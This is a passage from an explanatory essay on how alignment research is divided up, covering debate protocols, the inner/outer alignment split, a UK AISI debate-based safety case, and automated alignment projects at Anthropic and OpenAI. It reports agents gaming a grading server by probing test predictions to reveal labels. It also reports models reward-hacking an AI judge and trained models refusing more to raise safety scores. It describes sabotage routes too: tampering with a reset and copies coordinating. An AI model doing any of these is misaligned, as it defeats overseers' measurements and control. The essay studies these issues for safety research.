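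Barnes was impressed by the proof but doubted that it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. Another researcher asked why, and suggested two possible reasons. She might have always known that the difficulty lay only in getting correct arguments accepted, though the result should still be news to most people, or she might think that Bob needed too much computation to be practical. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a problem about correct arguments, because anyone can avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem in 2020 was to tell long honest arguments from broken ones, and she did not think the new protocol solved the original examples.

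Barnes's distinction seems right, and how much it matters depends on how many important truths have stable arguments. She thought it was easy to find some that don't, though they might be rare. She also acknowledged that the honest physics debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

### How much the whole tree helps

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) asked how many claims at the bottom of the tree a human would still have to judge if the reviewer saw the whole tree and had an honest assistant. In a tree of depth d where every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, being right with probability 1 − δ takes at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ judgements. For a conclusion that rests on 100 necessary steps, being right 99% of the time takes at least 98 judgements, so seeing the whole tree saves almost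 no work.

With stable splits, the reviewer can do far better. If Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must fail to support it, so a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time. If the claim about each paper rests on another such vote, and so on for three levels, the tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. A random path still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim, and about 190 random paths have a 95% chance of finding one. The reviewer only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the claims, not which claims are doubtful.

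The lower limit assumes that any claim could be wrong and that the reviewer learns about the claims only by having a human judge them one at a time. It does not apply to someone who can answer the root question another way, for example with the Miller–Rabin test.

### Tests with language models

Most 2026 experiments on debate measure whether it helps a judge, not whether it exposes buried flaws. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer, on coding, logic and mathematics problems. Debate did better when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), based on 200 debates, also suggests that the judge's ability matters. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026),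 a model trained directly on an AI judge's ratings of its mathematics received steadily higher ratings while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried prover-estimator debate itself. Two Llama models with a billion parameters each played Alice and Bob on multiple-choice questions about long passages, and stronger models judged the final claims. During training, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not clearly learn either.

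Guan and Hou attributed this failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training teaches a model, not merely to the models' size. But all their models were tiny by 2026 standards, and they kept the debates shallow to save computation, so the failure is weak evidence about what current systems could learn. They also didn't test the protocol's main purpose, because they built no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Their most relevant finding is that Alice's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Nothing in the training directly rewarded her for dividing a claim well.

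### When the split itself is wrong

In the factor example, the split is sound and the mistake is in an answer at the bottom of the tree. By contrast, a reviewer checking for a wrong top-level split knows where to look. A tree with three branches at each of four levels has 40 splits, but only one is at the top. The reviewer can check it by comparing the root question with the three subtasks and the rule for combining their answers, without reading the rest of the tree.

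The theorems about debate assume that this check works, so they do not show that it does. Brown-Cohen's and Li's teams both start from sound splits. Li, Xun and colleagues require that people can easily verify soundness, and a debater whose split fails the check loses immediately.

Barnes and Christiano's rules let a debater challenge a split by arguing about which answer is better given all the subquestions and subanswers in that round. This is meant for arguments whose claims are each true but misleading together, like the one about the film banned in China. A debater can explain in words what is missing, unlike the critic in Ought's experiment, who could use only quotations.

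A reviewer can look at a single split and catch a missing subtask or a wrong rule, such as multiplying the two safeguards' failure rates. To find an overlooked dependency, such as the transit solvers' conflicting timetables, the reviewer must compare answers from different parts of the tree. Seeing the whole tree helps most here, but 81 answers make 3,240 pairs to compare.

The tree may contain no sign of a false premise that its subtasks share. *Theoria* (2026), a paper on checking AI reasoning step by step, gives the example of a solution that misreads "at most" as "at least" and then reasons correctly, so every later step passes. Comparing the starting point with the original wording catches some of these mistakes but can miss subtle ones. To check a premise about the world, the reviewer needs outside evidence. When a subtask measures a stand-in for what it is meant to measure, the reviewer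 can see this in the wording but still has to judge whether the difference matters.

Reviewers can look for buried mistakes and bad splits in the same pass. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) repeatedly divides a written solution in two and has a model search for errors in the full text and in every piece. The full text shows problems with the overall argument, and the pieces focus the model on particular steps.

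A top-level split also becomes hard to check when the case for it is long. A planner may claim that five subtasks cover everything that matters and defend this with dozens of claims about what can safely be left out. The reviewer then knows which split to doubt, but has to check another 100-step argument to find out whether the doubt is justified.

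## Do researchers agree on how to split the alignment problem?

Researchers have proposed several top-level splits of alignment research and do not agree on any of them. To check the split, a reviewer first has to know which one researchers are using.

The best-known split separates outer alignment from inner alignment. Developers train a model by adjusting it until it scores well on a training objective, a rule for grading its behaviour (also called a reward function or loss function). The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that outer alignment is the problem of matching this objective to what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model that pursues the objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) drew attention to inner alignment because a trained model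 may itself search for ways to achieve some goal, and that goal may differ from the objective.

Suppose developers want a robot to collect gold coins from mazes. Outer alignment fails if they reward it for every metal disc and it collects washers. Inner alignment fails if they reward it only for gold coins but it learns to head for corners because every coin in training was in one.

The rule for recombining the parts is that if the training objective (O) matches what people want (H), and the model's own goal (G) matches O, then G matches H. This is valid if "matches" means "is identical to", but when the matches are approximate, the errors can add up. If O agrees with H in 95% of situations and G agrees with O in 95%, then G may disagree with H in up to 10%, and a capable model might steer towards exactly those situations. The rule also assumes that the model has a goal, which may not be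 true of every model.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness. The two kinds are, roughly, whether developers could afford to train the system and whether it would be useful enough to compete with less safe ones. The original split needs these extra subtasks if the root question is how to get companies to build an aligned system, but not if it is only how to build one.

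### Two problems that may be harder than one

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had found the split appealing but changed his mind when he tried and failed to imagine a real situation in which both parts were solved. Turner (2022) argued in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that each part may be harder than alignment itself, and that neither is necessary.

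Christiano had described a two-step plan: develop an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that pursues only that objective. Turner objected that an AI that wants high grades is different from one that wants what the grades are supposed to measure. If developers train an AI to maximise the number of diamonds an expert expects its plans to produce, the AI has a reason to look for plans that fool the expert. Turner was 95% confident that any such grading procedure can be fooled. In a comment on a draft, Christiano said the objective need not be exact, as long as the AI cannot predict where it departs from what people want.

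Turner also argued that the objective does not have to express the goal at all. A trainer may give a dog a treat for lifting its front paws because this helps teach it to stand on its hind legs, even though the trainer does not want a dog that lifts its paws as often as possible. In Turner's view, developers should likewise choose rewards for their effect on what the AI learns.

Finally, Turner saw no need for an AI that cares about only one thing. People do not simply pursue the reward signals in their own brains. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade, for example, is certainly not doing so. If the split would count human values as an inner alignment failure, the only known way of producing those values is one that the split tells researchers to avoid. Turner guessed that this was about one bit of evidence against the split, which would halve the odds that it is a good one.

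Turner presented the case for the split himself, in a dialogue with an imagined opponent. The opponent argued that the split usefully separates what an AI should care about from how to make it care, and that developers control reward functions much better than they control what a model learns to value. The opponent added that it doesn't matter how human values arose, because engineers built aeroplanes without flapping wings. Turner agreed that developers have more control over rewards, and that for a game like chess they can simply reward winning. He doubted that this would work for an AI with general abilities, but did not offer a complete plan of his own.

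Most of this criticism is not about a decomposition error in the strict sense, because if researchers found a perfect objective and a model that pursued it perfectly, they would have an aligned AI. Turner's complaint is like objecting to dividing the search for a factor of RSA-2048 into 1,000 intervals. The split is sound, but nobody can do the subtasks and there may be an easier way.

The split becomes unsound when researchers use it to decide whether alignment is possible. Suppose no perfect objective exists, but some other training method would produce an aligned AI. If a team then correctly reported that outer alignment is impossible, the planner would wrongly conclude that alignment is impossible. The error is assuming that an aligned AI has to come from an aligned objective. Hubinger had already acknowledged this error in a passage that Turner quotes, where he says "our biggest mistake"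 in formulating the terms was presuming that this approach was the right way to build an aligned model.

Someone working only on outer alignment would have had a hint that it was the wrong subtask. Turner points out that nobody has found an objective that would safely get a powerful AI to make diamonds, or even to copy one strawberry and then stop. This repeated failure could also mean that alignment is hard, and Turner counts it as some evidence for both explanations.

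He also gave an argument that could show that a very literal version of outer alignment is impossible. Any grading procedure has to run on a physical machine, so an AI with enough influence over the world can always get a higher grade by tampering with the output. A solver who found this argument would know, without seeing the rest of the problem, that the subtask was impossible, but wouldn't know whether the planner had another way to solve the whole problem.

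### Where one part ends and the other begins

Researchers also disagree about what belongs in each part. One of them tested this by giving more than ten full-time alignment researchers a story about an AI that writes changes to software. During training, programmers always judge correctly whether a change is useful, and the AI gets a reward if it is. After deployment, the AI imprisons people and forces them to approve useless changes. Most of the group called this an outer alignment failure. In a second version, the AI had known that it was in training and had written useful changes only to win the programmers' trust. Almost everyone called this an inner alignment failure. But the second version only adds detail to the first, so if it is clearly an inner failure, the first cannot clearly be an outer one. The participants changed their minds fairly quickly once they discussed it.

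*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) explains one source of the confusion. Suppose a model behaves competently but badly in a new environment. A natural test is to check how much reward the original reward function would give that behaviour. High reward means the outer part failed, and low reward means the inner part did. But if the new environment is very different from the training one, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it, and they may give different rewards.

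Before Turner's essay, researchers in an online discussion tried to clarify the terms by diagramming which subgoals together achieve alignment. They found two ways of splitting the problem that used similar names for different things.

| Part | Split by goals | Split by situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outer | The objective matches what people want | The objective matches what people want in the training situations |
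| Inner | The model has a goal, and it matches the objective | The model's behaviour stays acceptable in new situations |
| Capability | The model is good at achieving its goal in many situations | The model stays competent in new situations |

Either column could work as a plan, but combining parts of both can leave out a subtask. Suppose one team takes its definition of the outer part from the right-hand column, and another takes its definition of the inner part from the left. The first team finds an objective that is right in every training situation, and the second builds a model that pursues this objective everywhere. The model then does the wrong thing as soon as it meets a situation in which the objective is wrong. Both teams could honestly report that they had solved the problem they were given, and they would have to compare definitions to notice the missing subtask.

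Wentworth, the critic of factored cognition, raised a more general objection in the same discussion. He had long suspected that a good split needs more than a complete list of necessary subgoals. Each subproblem should also involve only a few components of the system, ideally one. Today's AI systems have fairly clear components, such as the training data, the objective, the training algorithm, and the model's architecture and starting parameters. Ideally, outer alignment would depend only on the objective, and inner alignment only on the architecture, starting parameters and algorithm. He thought researchers would have to take other problems out of both parts to achieve this.

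His reason was that separate teams should be able to solve their subproblems without creating problems for one another. For example, one team might design an objective that requires a person to spend an hour on every grade, while another develops a training method that requires a million grades a day. Each solution is good on its own, but using them together would take a million hours of human grading a day. The planner has overlooked a dependency, and neither team could discover it without learning what the other was doing.

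The diagram's author defended imperfect splits because tackling all of alignment at once sounds too hard, and because a solution to one part can inspire progress elsewhere even if it never becomes a component of the final answer. The example was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Its inventor first found methods with one desirable property each, then methods with several, and finally one with all of them. The finished method has no parts that correspond to the earlier subproblems.

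This is a good reason to divide a problem you intend to solve yourself, but a weaker reason to delegate the pieces, because the final step was to solve the whole problem again using everything learned from the parts. A planner who only combines the subanswers by a fixed rule would skip that step.

*My decomposition of the alignment problem* explains that splitting a problem into independent subproblems helps because the options in each then add up instead of multiplying. If two subproblems each have 1,000 candidate solutions and do not affect each other, a researcher can search them separately and check 2,000 candidates. If they do affect each other, there are a million combinations. The essay stresses that which parts are independent depends on the problem, not on who divides it. It proposes separating what developers can decide before an AI has formed a model of the world from what they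 can decide afterwards, when the AI has learned about human values and people can inspect what it has learned. The essay says these two parts seem mostly independent, but later acknowledges that decisions about the AI's goal should influence how developers design its model of the world.

### Dividing a safety argument instead

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, starts from the safety case it would eventually like to make. A safety case is a claim-by-claim argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British industry has used safety cases formally since 1965, starting with nuclear power, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In 2025, UK AISI announced that its alignment team would sketch safety cases for AI systems that do not exist yet, look for gaps, and turn those gaps into research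 problems for specialists not then working on alignment. The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, pays outside researchers to work on such problems.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. Its operators then reset the data centre. The developers have trained the agent with prover-estimator debate, and the argument for its safety rests on four claims. The last column shows who would work on each claim, inferred from UK AISI's agenda and the evidence each claim needs.

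| Claim | Main evidence needed | Who would work on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | The agent is not avoiding strategies that would earn it more reward | Learning theorists, interpretability researchers |
| An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers | A proof about the rules of the debate, and tests of human judges | Complexity theorists, cognitive scientists |
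| The error rate stays low after deployment | Training continues correctly while the agent works | Machine learning researchers |
| The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how the agent could do damage | Security experts |

A calculation connects the claims. If the agent takes n actions in a run and at most a fraction ε of them are bad, it takes at most about εn bad actions. The run is safe if effective sabotage needs more than that. With 10,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, the agent takes about ten bad actions, so it can't carry out sabotage that needs 50.

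This works only if the runs are isolated from one another. If ten runs could coordinate, they would have about 100 bad actions between them. In that case, the theorist's estimate of the error rate and the security expert's estimate of how many bad actions sabotage takes would both still be correct. Buhl and colleagues noticed this dependency because they were combining the two estimates. They warn that the agent might tamper with the reset, or that copies of the same model might coordinate without exchanging messages.

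Buhl and colleagues also found a conflict in the claim that good play leads to correct answers. Some earlier rules let a debater question a copy of its opponent, which exposes an opponent who uses a word like "iceberg" in two different senses. Prover-estimator debate, which they chose because it may solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, has no such step. Their choice therefore reopens the problem of ambiguous words, as Wentworth feared, though they hope that future rules can combine both remedies. A complexity theorist assigned only the problem of obfuscated arguments could solve it perfectly without ever coming across the problem of ambiguous words.

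Other gaps became new research problems. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes an AI research assistant that gives only reasonable answers but systematically steers people away from a promising direction. Checking each answer would not reveal the steering, so the team started looking for ways to make a model choose among good answers without favouring a hidden goal.

UK AISI writes that the dependencies between areas of alignment research are often hard to spot, which is one reason for drawing up a safety case. But it also expects that researchers can tackle most of the resulting questions separately and understand them without a full picture of the safety case. This makes it much easier to recruit specialists, but many of them may not know enough to question the split, although they can read the published sketch of the safety case.

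Critics have said that subtasks are missing. One reader of the agenda thought that most of its problems concerned either theorems about debate or precise definitions for vague ideas, and that it left out how to develop such ideas gradually when they are too large to define in advance. The reader gave the example of systematic human error, which could grow to include the whole alignment problem. The team replied that it did not plan to model every human error. It would assume that people are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions, and have the debate output uncertainty whenever errors of that size could change the answer. Someone working on human error alone could well have raised this objection, because they would notice their subtask growing.

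UK AISI also acknowledges that its agenda for the fund covers some areas in more detail than others, largely because of what its teams and collaborators have worked on. Much of the alignment part concerns debate and similar methods. A specialist who receives one of these problems cannot tell whether it is on the list because it matters most or because the planners knew most about it.

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering, argue that the split leaves out dependencies. They criticise an earlier UK AISI proposal for separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, the first and largest part of a model's training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They also object to arguments that a system is safe because its developers tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because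 it did not crash in tests. The objection about testing fits the debate sketch less well, since most of the sketch's argument is about how developers train the agent. The objection about dependencies still applies to some extent, because the sketch starts with a model that has already gone through pretraining. Someone assessing only the pretraining stage might suspect that later training could undo their conclusions, but would not know whether a colleague was checking for this.

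Turner's objections also partly apply to the sketch. Like the older split, it requires a game in which honesty earns the most reward and a model that has learned to play that game nearly perfectly. Turner questioned using elaborate reward schemes such as debate when researchers cannot yet predict what much simpler rewards would teach. The sketch requires less than the plan he attacked, because the agent has to behave as the game rewards but can also care about other things. If he is right, though, every specialist in the table could succeed at a task that was harder than necessary.

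### What the critics could see

Turner, Wentworth and Hubinger all knew the root question, the subtasks and how the answers were supposed to fit together. Their criticisms are evidence that people can find fault with a top-level split when they can see all of it, but not that somebody with only one subtask would do the same. Turner's test was to imagine both parts solved at once, which a solver who has heard of only one part cannot do.

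Researchers who could see the whole problem still took time to question the split. Hubinger helped introduce it in 2019 and only later described its main premise as a mistake. Turner's essay came more than three years after the original paper, and he had accepted the split for part of that time. AI agents may question it sooner, but only if somebody asks them to and gives them enough information.

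Delegated solvers might still notice some of these problems. Someone working only on outer alignment could see the failure to find a safe objective for making diamonds and the argument about tampering, but not the missing subtask between the two columns of definitions or the need to isolate the agent's runs.

The critics also disagree with one another. Turner wanted researchers to drop the inner and outer split, Wentworth wanted parts that more closely match the components of an AI system, and the diagram's author found even imperfect parts useful. No experiment has settled who is right, because nobody has built a superhuman AI using each approach and compared the results. A planner who gave the whole problem to a hundred AI reviewers might also receive conflicting objections, and would still have to decide which to act on.

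## How do automated alignment projects divide the work today?

In two automated alignment projects that Anthropic published in 2026, people picked a narrow question with a numerical score, and AI agents looked for ways to raise the score. The agents were not asked to divide the alignment problem. Each was an automated alignment researcher, meaning that it proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed the results with little human help.

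### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, a version of the problem of training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well. A small model stands in for the people. This weak teacher, with half a billion parameters, labels training examples and makes many mistakes. A strong student with 4 billion parameters learns from those labels. The question is how well the student can do without ever seeing the correct labels.

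In the main experiment, the models had to say which of two chatbot answers was better. The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time. A student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

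People chose the problem, the models, the data and the score. They also made the only division of the work, by giving each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague research direction. For comparison, they ran nine agents without directions. The agents with directions improved faster and reached a higher final score, while the others soon converged on a few approaches.

This kind of split tolerates mistakes because every agent worked on the whole problem from a different angle, and recombining the results meant keeping the method with the best score. If eight directions fail, the ninth can still succeed. Leaving out a good direction may lower the final score, but it doesn't make a bad method look good, whereas leaving out the search for risks could make a bad transit design look good.

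Each agent had its own closed-off computing environment, but the agents posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. They all knew the problem they were trying to solve, so an agent could notice if its direction was poor. But they could not test whether a high score on two small models would help anyone align a large one.

During development, Wen and colleagues also tried splitting the research by stage. Agents had to propose an idea, plan, write code, test it briefly, run the full training and analyse the results, always in that order. They did worse than agents with no prescribed workflow. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, agents following the workflow had to go on to a full experiment, whereas agents that could choose their own steps would check the assumption with a quick test first. Results were also much worse when Claude wrote a list of specific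 ideas in advance, partly because many of them sounded good but didn't work.

These comparisons, which the researchers did not repeat at full scale, suggest that the way work is split can hold back even capable research agents, and that it helps to let them change the plan as results come in. PEAR's planners also did better when they could remember earlier rounds.

### The transfer to a production model

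The best method from the chat data also worked on mathematics and coding data. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and then relies more on the student's own initial opinion. On the production data, those opinions were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the opinions badly, because they made the model choose A or B without reasoning first. If so, the failure was an execution error by the people who transferred the method, and we can learn little from it about the agents' task.

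One could also conclude that the agents solved the subtask without achieving the wider aim. The project was supposed to produce progress on alignment, and it used a score on two small models as a proxy for that progress. Wen and colleagues partly agree, since they write that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents worked with.

One attempt with one method is too little to decide whether the elicitation or the score was at fault, but more experiments could settle it. If the method works once the model can reason before choosing, the elicitation was at fault. If several of the top methods fail however carefully people elicit the model's opinions, the score was a poor stand-in. Even the single attempt exposed a possible problem that people could not have seen from the agents' scores alone.

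The agents also found faults in the score. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could label answers without using the teacher. On the coding problems, agents ran the code. Agents also exploited the server that graded their predictions by changing the prediction for one test example and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

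None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Some relied on patterns in the mathematics and coding data, and the test data did not expose them because the harder problems held out for testing had the same patterns. So the solvers found the fault in their subtask before the planners did, and used it to score higher. When the researchers noticed, they switched the main experiment to the chat data, which was harder to exploit, and kept the other two datasets for checking the results.

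### Ten alignment failures, one at a time

Anthropic's second project divided the work further. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten ways a model can misbehave: sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of holding to the truth), deception, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violation, concealing uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks, and giving in to prompt injection. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to find a training method that would reduce it in a small model. The researchers used five small models in all and matched each failure with one that had plenty of room to improve.

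An agent's briefing covered only its own failure. It defined the behaviour, named three to five benchmarks (standard tests) and gave the model's current scores. The agent could also read the results of the other four agents on its team. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

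The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, although the ordinary average would be 60%. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking.

An extra experiment shows why several benchmarks were needed. A team of agents that tried to improve only one prompt-injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two others that the team never saw, its best method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. This is a clear decomposition error because the agents did their subtask well, but the subtask measured a stand-in for resistance to prompt injection, and only tests from outside the subtask exposed the problem.

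With several benchmarks per failure, the methods generalised much better. For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced nearly all the failures when tested with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI system invents situations and talks with the model over several turns to draw out bad behaviour.

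The check for lost capabilities was weaker. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below that of the original model. Since each test had only 200 or 300 questions, a model could lose about 11 to 13 points and still pass. Instruction following got worse with all ten winning methods, and with five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic acknowledges that the methods may also have harmed capabilities nobody measured.

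### Did anyone combine the ten fixes?

Chen and colleagues do not report combining the ten fixes in one model. Each method is a program that trains a model, so they could have run all ten on the same model, one after another, and then repeated all the tests. Even if no fix undid another, the losses in instruction following might add up, and the final model could then fail a check that every fix had passed separately. No single team could see this dependency between subtasks.

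The researchers knew that reducing one failure can worsen another, and they studied this problem in separate experiments. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The score was the geometric mean of the gaps closed for the behaviours that improved, multiplied by the share of the ten that improved. The researchers also rejected any attempt that had certain side effects, such as making the model refuse harmless requests more often.

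| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts scored | 340 | 227 |
| Attempts that improved all ten behaviours | 116 | 141 |
| Attempts rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for excessive refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Best accepted score | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Best rejected score | 48.0 | 54.4 |

So one model can improve on all ten behaviours at once. Conflicts between the behaviours were common but mostly small. 135 of the 340 attempts on the first model made it more willing to help with something harmful, but the check for significant setbacks on any of the ten behaviours rejected only two attempts. The larger conflict was between safety and usefulness. In both experiments, the agents could get much higher safety scores by making the model refuse more.

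These experiments do not show that the ten separate fixes are compatible. An agent that receives all ten scores can drop a method that improves one behaviour but worsens another, whereas an agent assigned one failure doesn't learn that its method made another behaviour worse. The joint list of ten also replaces some problems, such as power seeking and prompt injection, with others, such as self-harm and child safety, though both lists include deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty.

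In their test closest to practical use, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 could design training data but not new training methods, and it had to work on ten failures at once. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The researchers caution that this result covers only the failures they measured and does not directly apply to overall alignment. Adding up such results could therefore produce a misleading safety assessment.

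People made the top-level split by choosing ten failures that researchers had already studied widely and could measure. A failure too new or too rare to have a benchmark cannot be on such a list. Chen and colleagues point this out, but an agent that receives only "reduce sycophancy" cannot add an eleventh failure to the list.

### Do starting directions help?

The August project also tested whether agents do better when people give them a direction. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers wrote 30 ideas for training methods. Chen and colleagues started a new run from each idea and compared these runs with 30 others that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which differed from the first project's result.

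They then tried to reproduce the advantage of variety on jailbreaks, using seven teams with no human idea, seven whose five agents shared one idea, and seven whose agents each had a different one. No arrangement was clearly better, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead. Different ideas made the search more varied at first, but this effect disappeared after about 20 methods, and all the teams eventually concentrated on one family of methods.

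The first project used an older model, a different problem and vague directions instead of detailed proposals, and any of these could explain the difference. It also compared only one team of each kind. Together, the two projects give little reason to think that the choice of starting directions usually limits such work. But people had chosen what to measure before either project started, so neither tested whether a better choice of problem or score would have mattered more. Wen and colleagues expect that it would, because they think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them.

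### What a success rate per task can tell

OpenAI instead measures how often agents finish the research tasks that its staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November. In October 2026, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

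At OpenAI, researchers decide most of how the work is divided. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), states that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The agents also start their own subagents, so they decide how to divide some of the lower-level tasks.

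A per-task success rate estimates how often a solver completes the subtask it receives, but not whether the subtasks together answer the original question. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a model more honest, and delegates nine experiments. Agents complete all nine, but none of the experiments tests the model in long conversations, where the method fails. The success rate is 100%, but the researcher wrongly concludes that the method works.

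Impossible subtasks lower the success rate, but so do weak agents. The rate also varies widely with the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

A change in what researchers delegate can therefore look like progress by the agents. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of the tasks are easy in March, the overall success rate is 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%. If 72% are easy in October, the rate rises to 46%, although the agents have not improved. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes the same point. OpenAI's agents almost certainly did improve over those months, but the two rates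 don't show by how much.

According to the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Some may have stepped in to fix a bug, and others to tell the agent that it was working on the wrong thing. If OpenAI counted these separately, it would learn how often its researchers correct a bad assignment during a task. It could also count the completed tasks whose results a researcher threw away because the question had been wrong. As agents need less help, people will have fewer chances to notice such mistakes during the work.

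### Agents that make more of the split themselves

Agents are starting to take over some of the planning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) tracks how much of the company's AI research and development its models carry out. Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, according to The Rundown AI. An agent that starts from a broad prompt has to decide on the steps itself. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

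People also supplied most of the main ideas at OpenAI, at least until recently. The researchers OpenAI interviewed said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that its coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also criticised the agents' research judgement.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes experiments that start from a given notion of the goal from conceptual work on what the goal should be and how to measure it. He considers the experiments the most obvious fit for current AI systems. Choosing how to split a project at the top level is mostly conceptual work, so on this view it would be one of the later tasks that agents take over.

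Some projects already let agents choose the question. In ResearchArena, the test environment of *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents come up with an idea, plan and run the experiments, and write a paper. People defined these stages and wrote guidelines for each. The study found that computing power was not the bottleneck and that one automated reviewer's scores were not trustworthy on their own. A review that also considered the agents' other output revealed three kinds of failure. A polished paper may therefore not be enough to judge whether an agent's plan was sound.

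Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, worries that agents working independently will pick the same AI safety projects, much as Wen's agents did when they had no assigned directions. He published a letter with short instructions for avoiding duplicates, meant for agents to find when they search the web. He ran about 5,300 agents, based on six Claude and GPT models, whose task was to find a research direction, and tried about 50 versions of the letter to see which ones agents would open and follow.

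If thousands of agents choose their own projects, nobody plans the top-level split, which is just the set of questions they pick. Duplicates waste effort, but a question that no agent picks is a missing subtask, and an agent busy with its own project has little reason to look for it. Spreading the agents across more questions would make such gaps less likely, but only among the questions that agents think of.

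## Would a flawed split of alignment research stay hidden?

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument that people might not notice a bad division of the alignment problem until a dangerous system was in use, even if AI agents did every piece well. All four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, and three of them helped write the institute's debate-based safety case sketch.

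### From many results to one number

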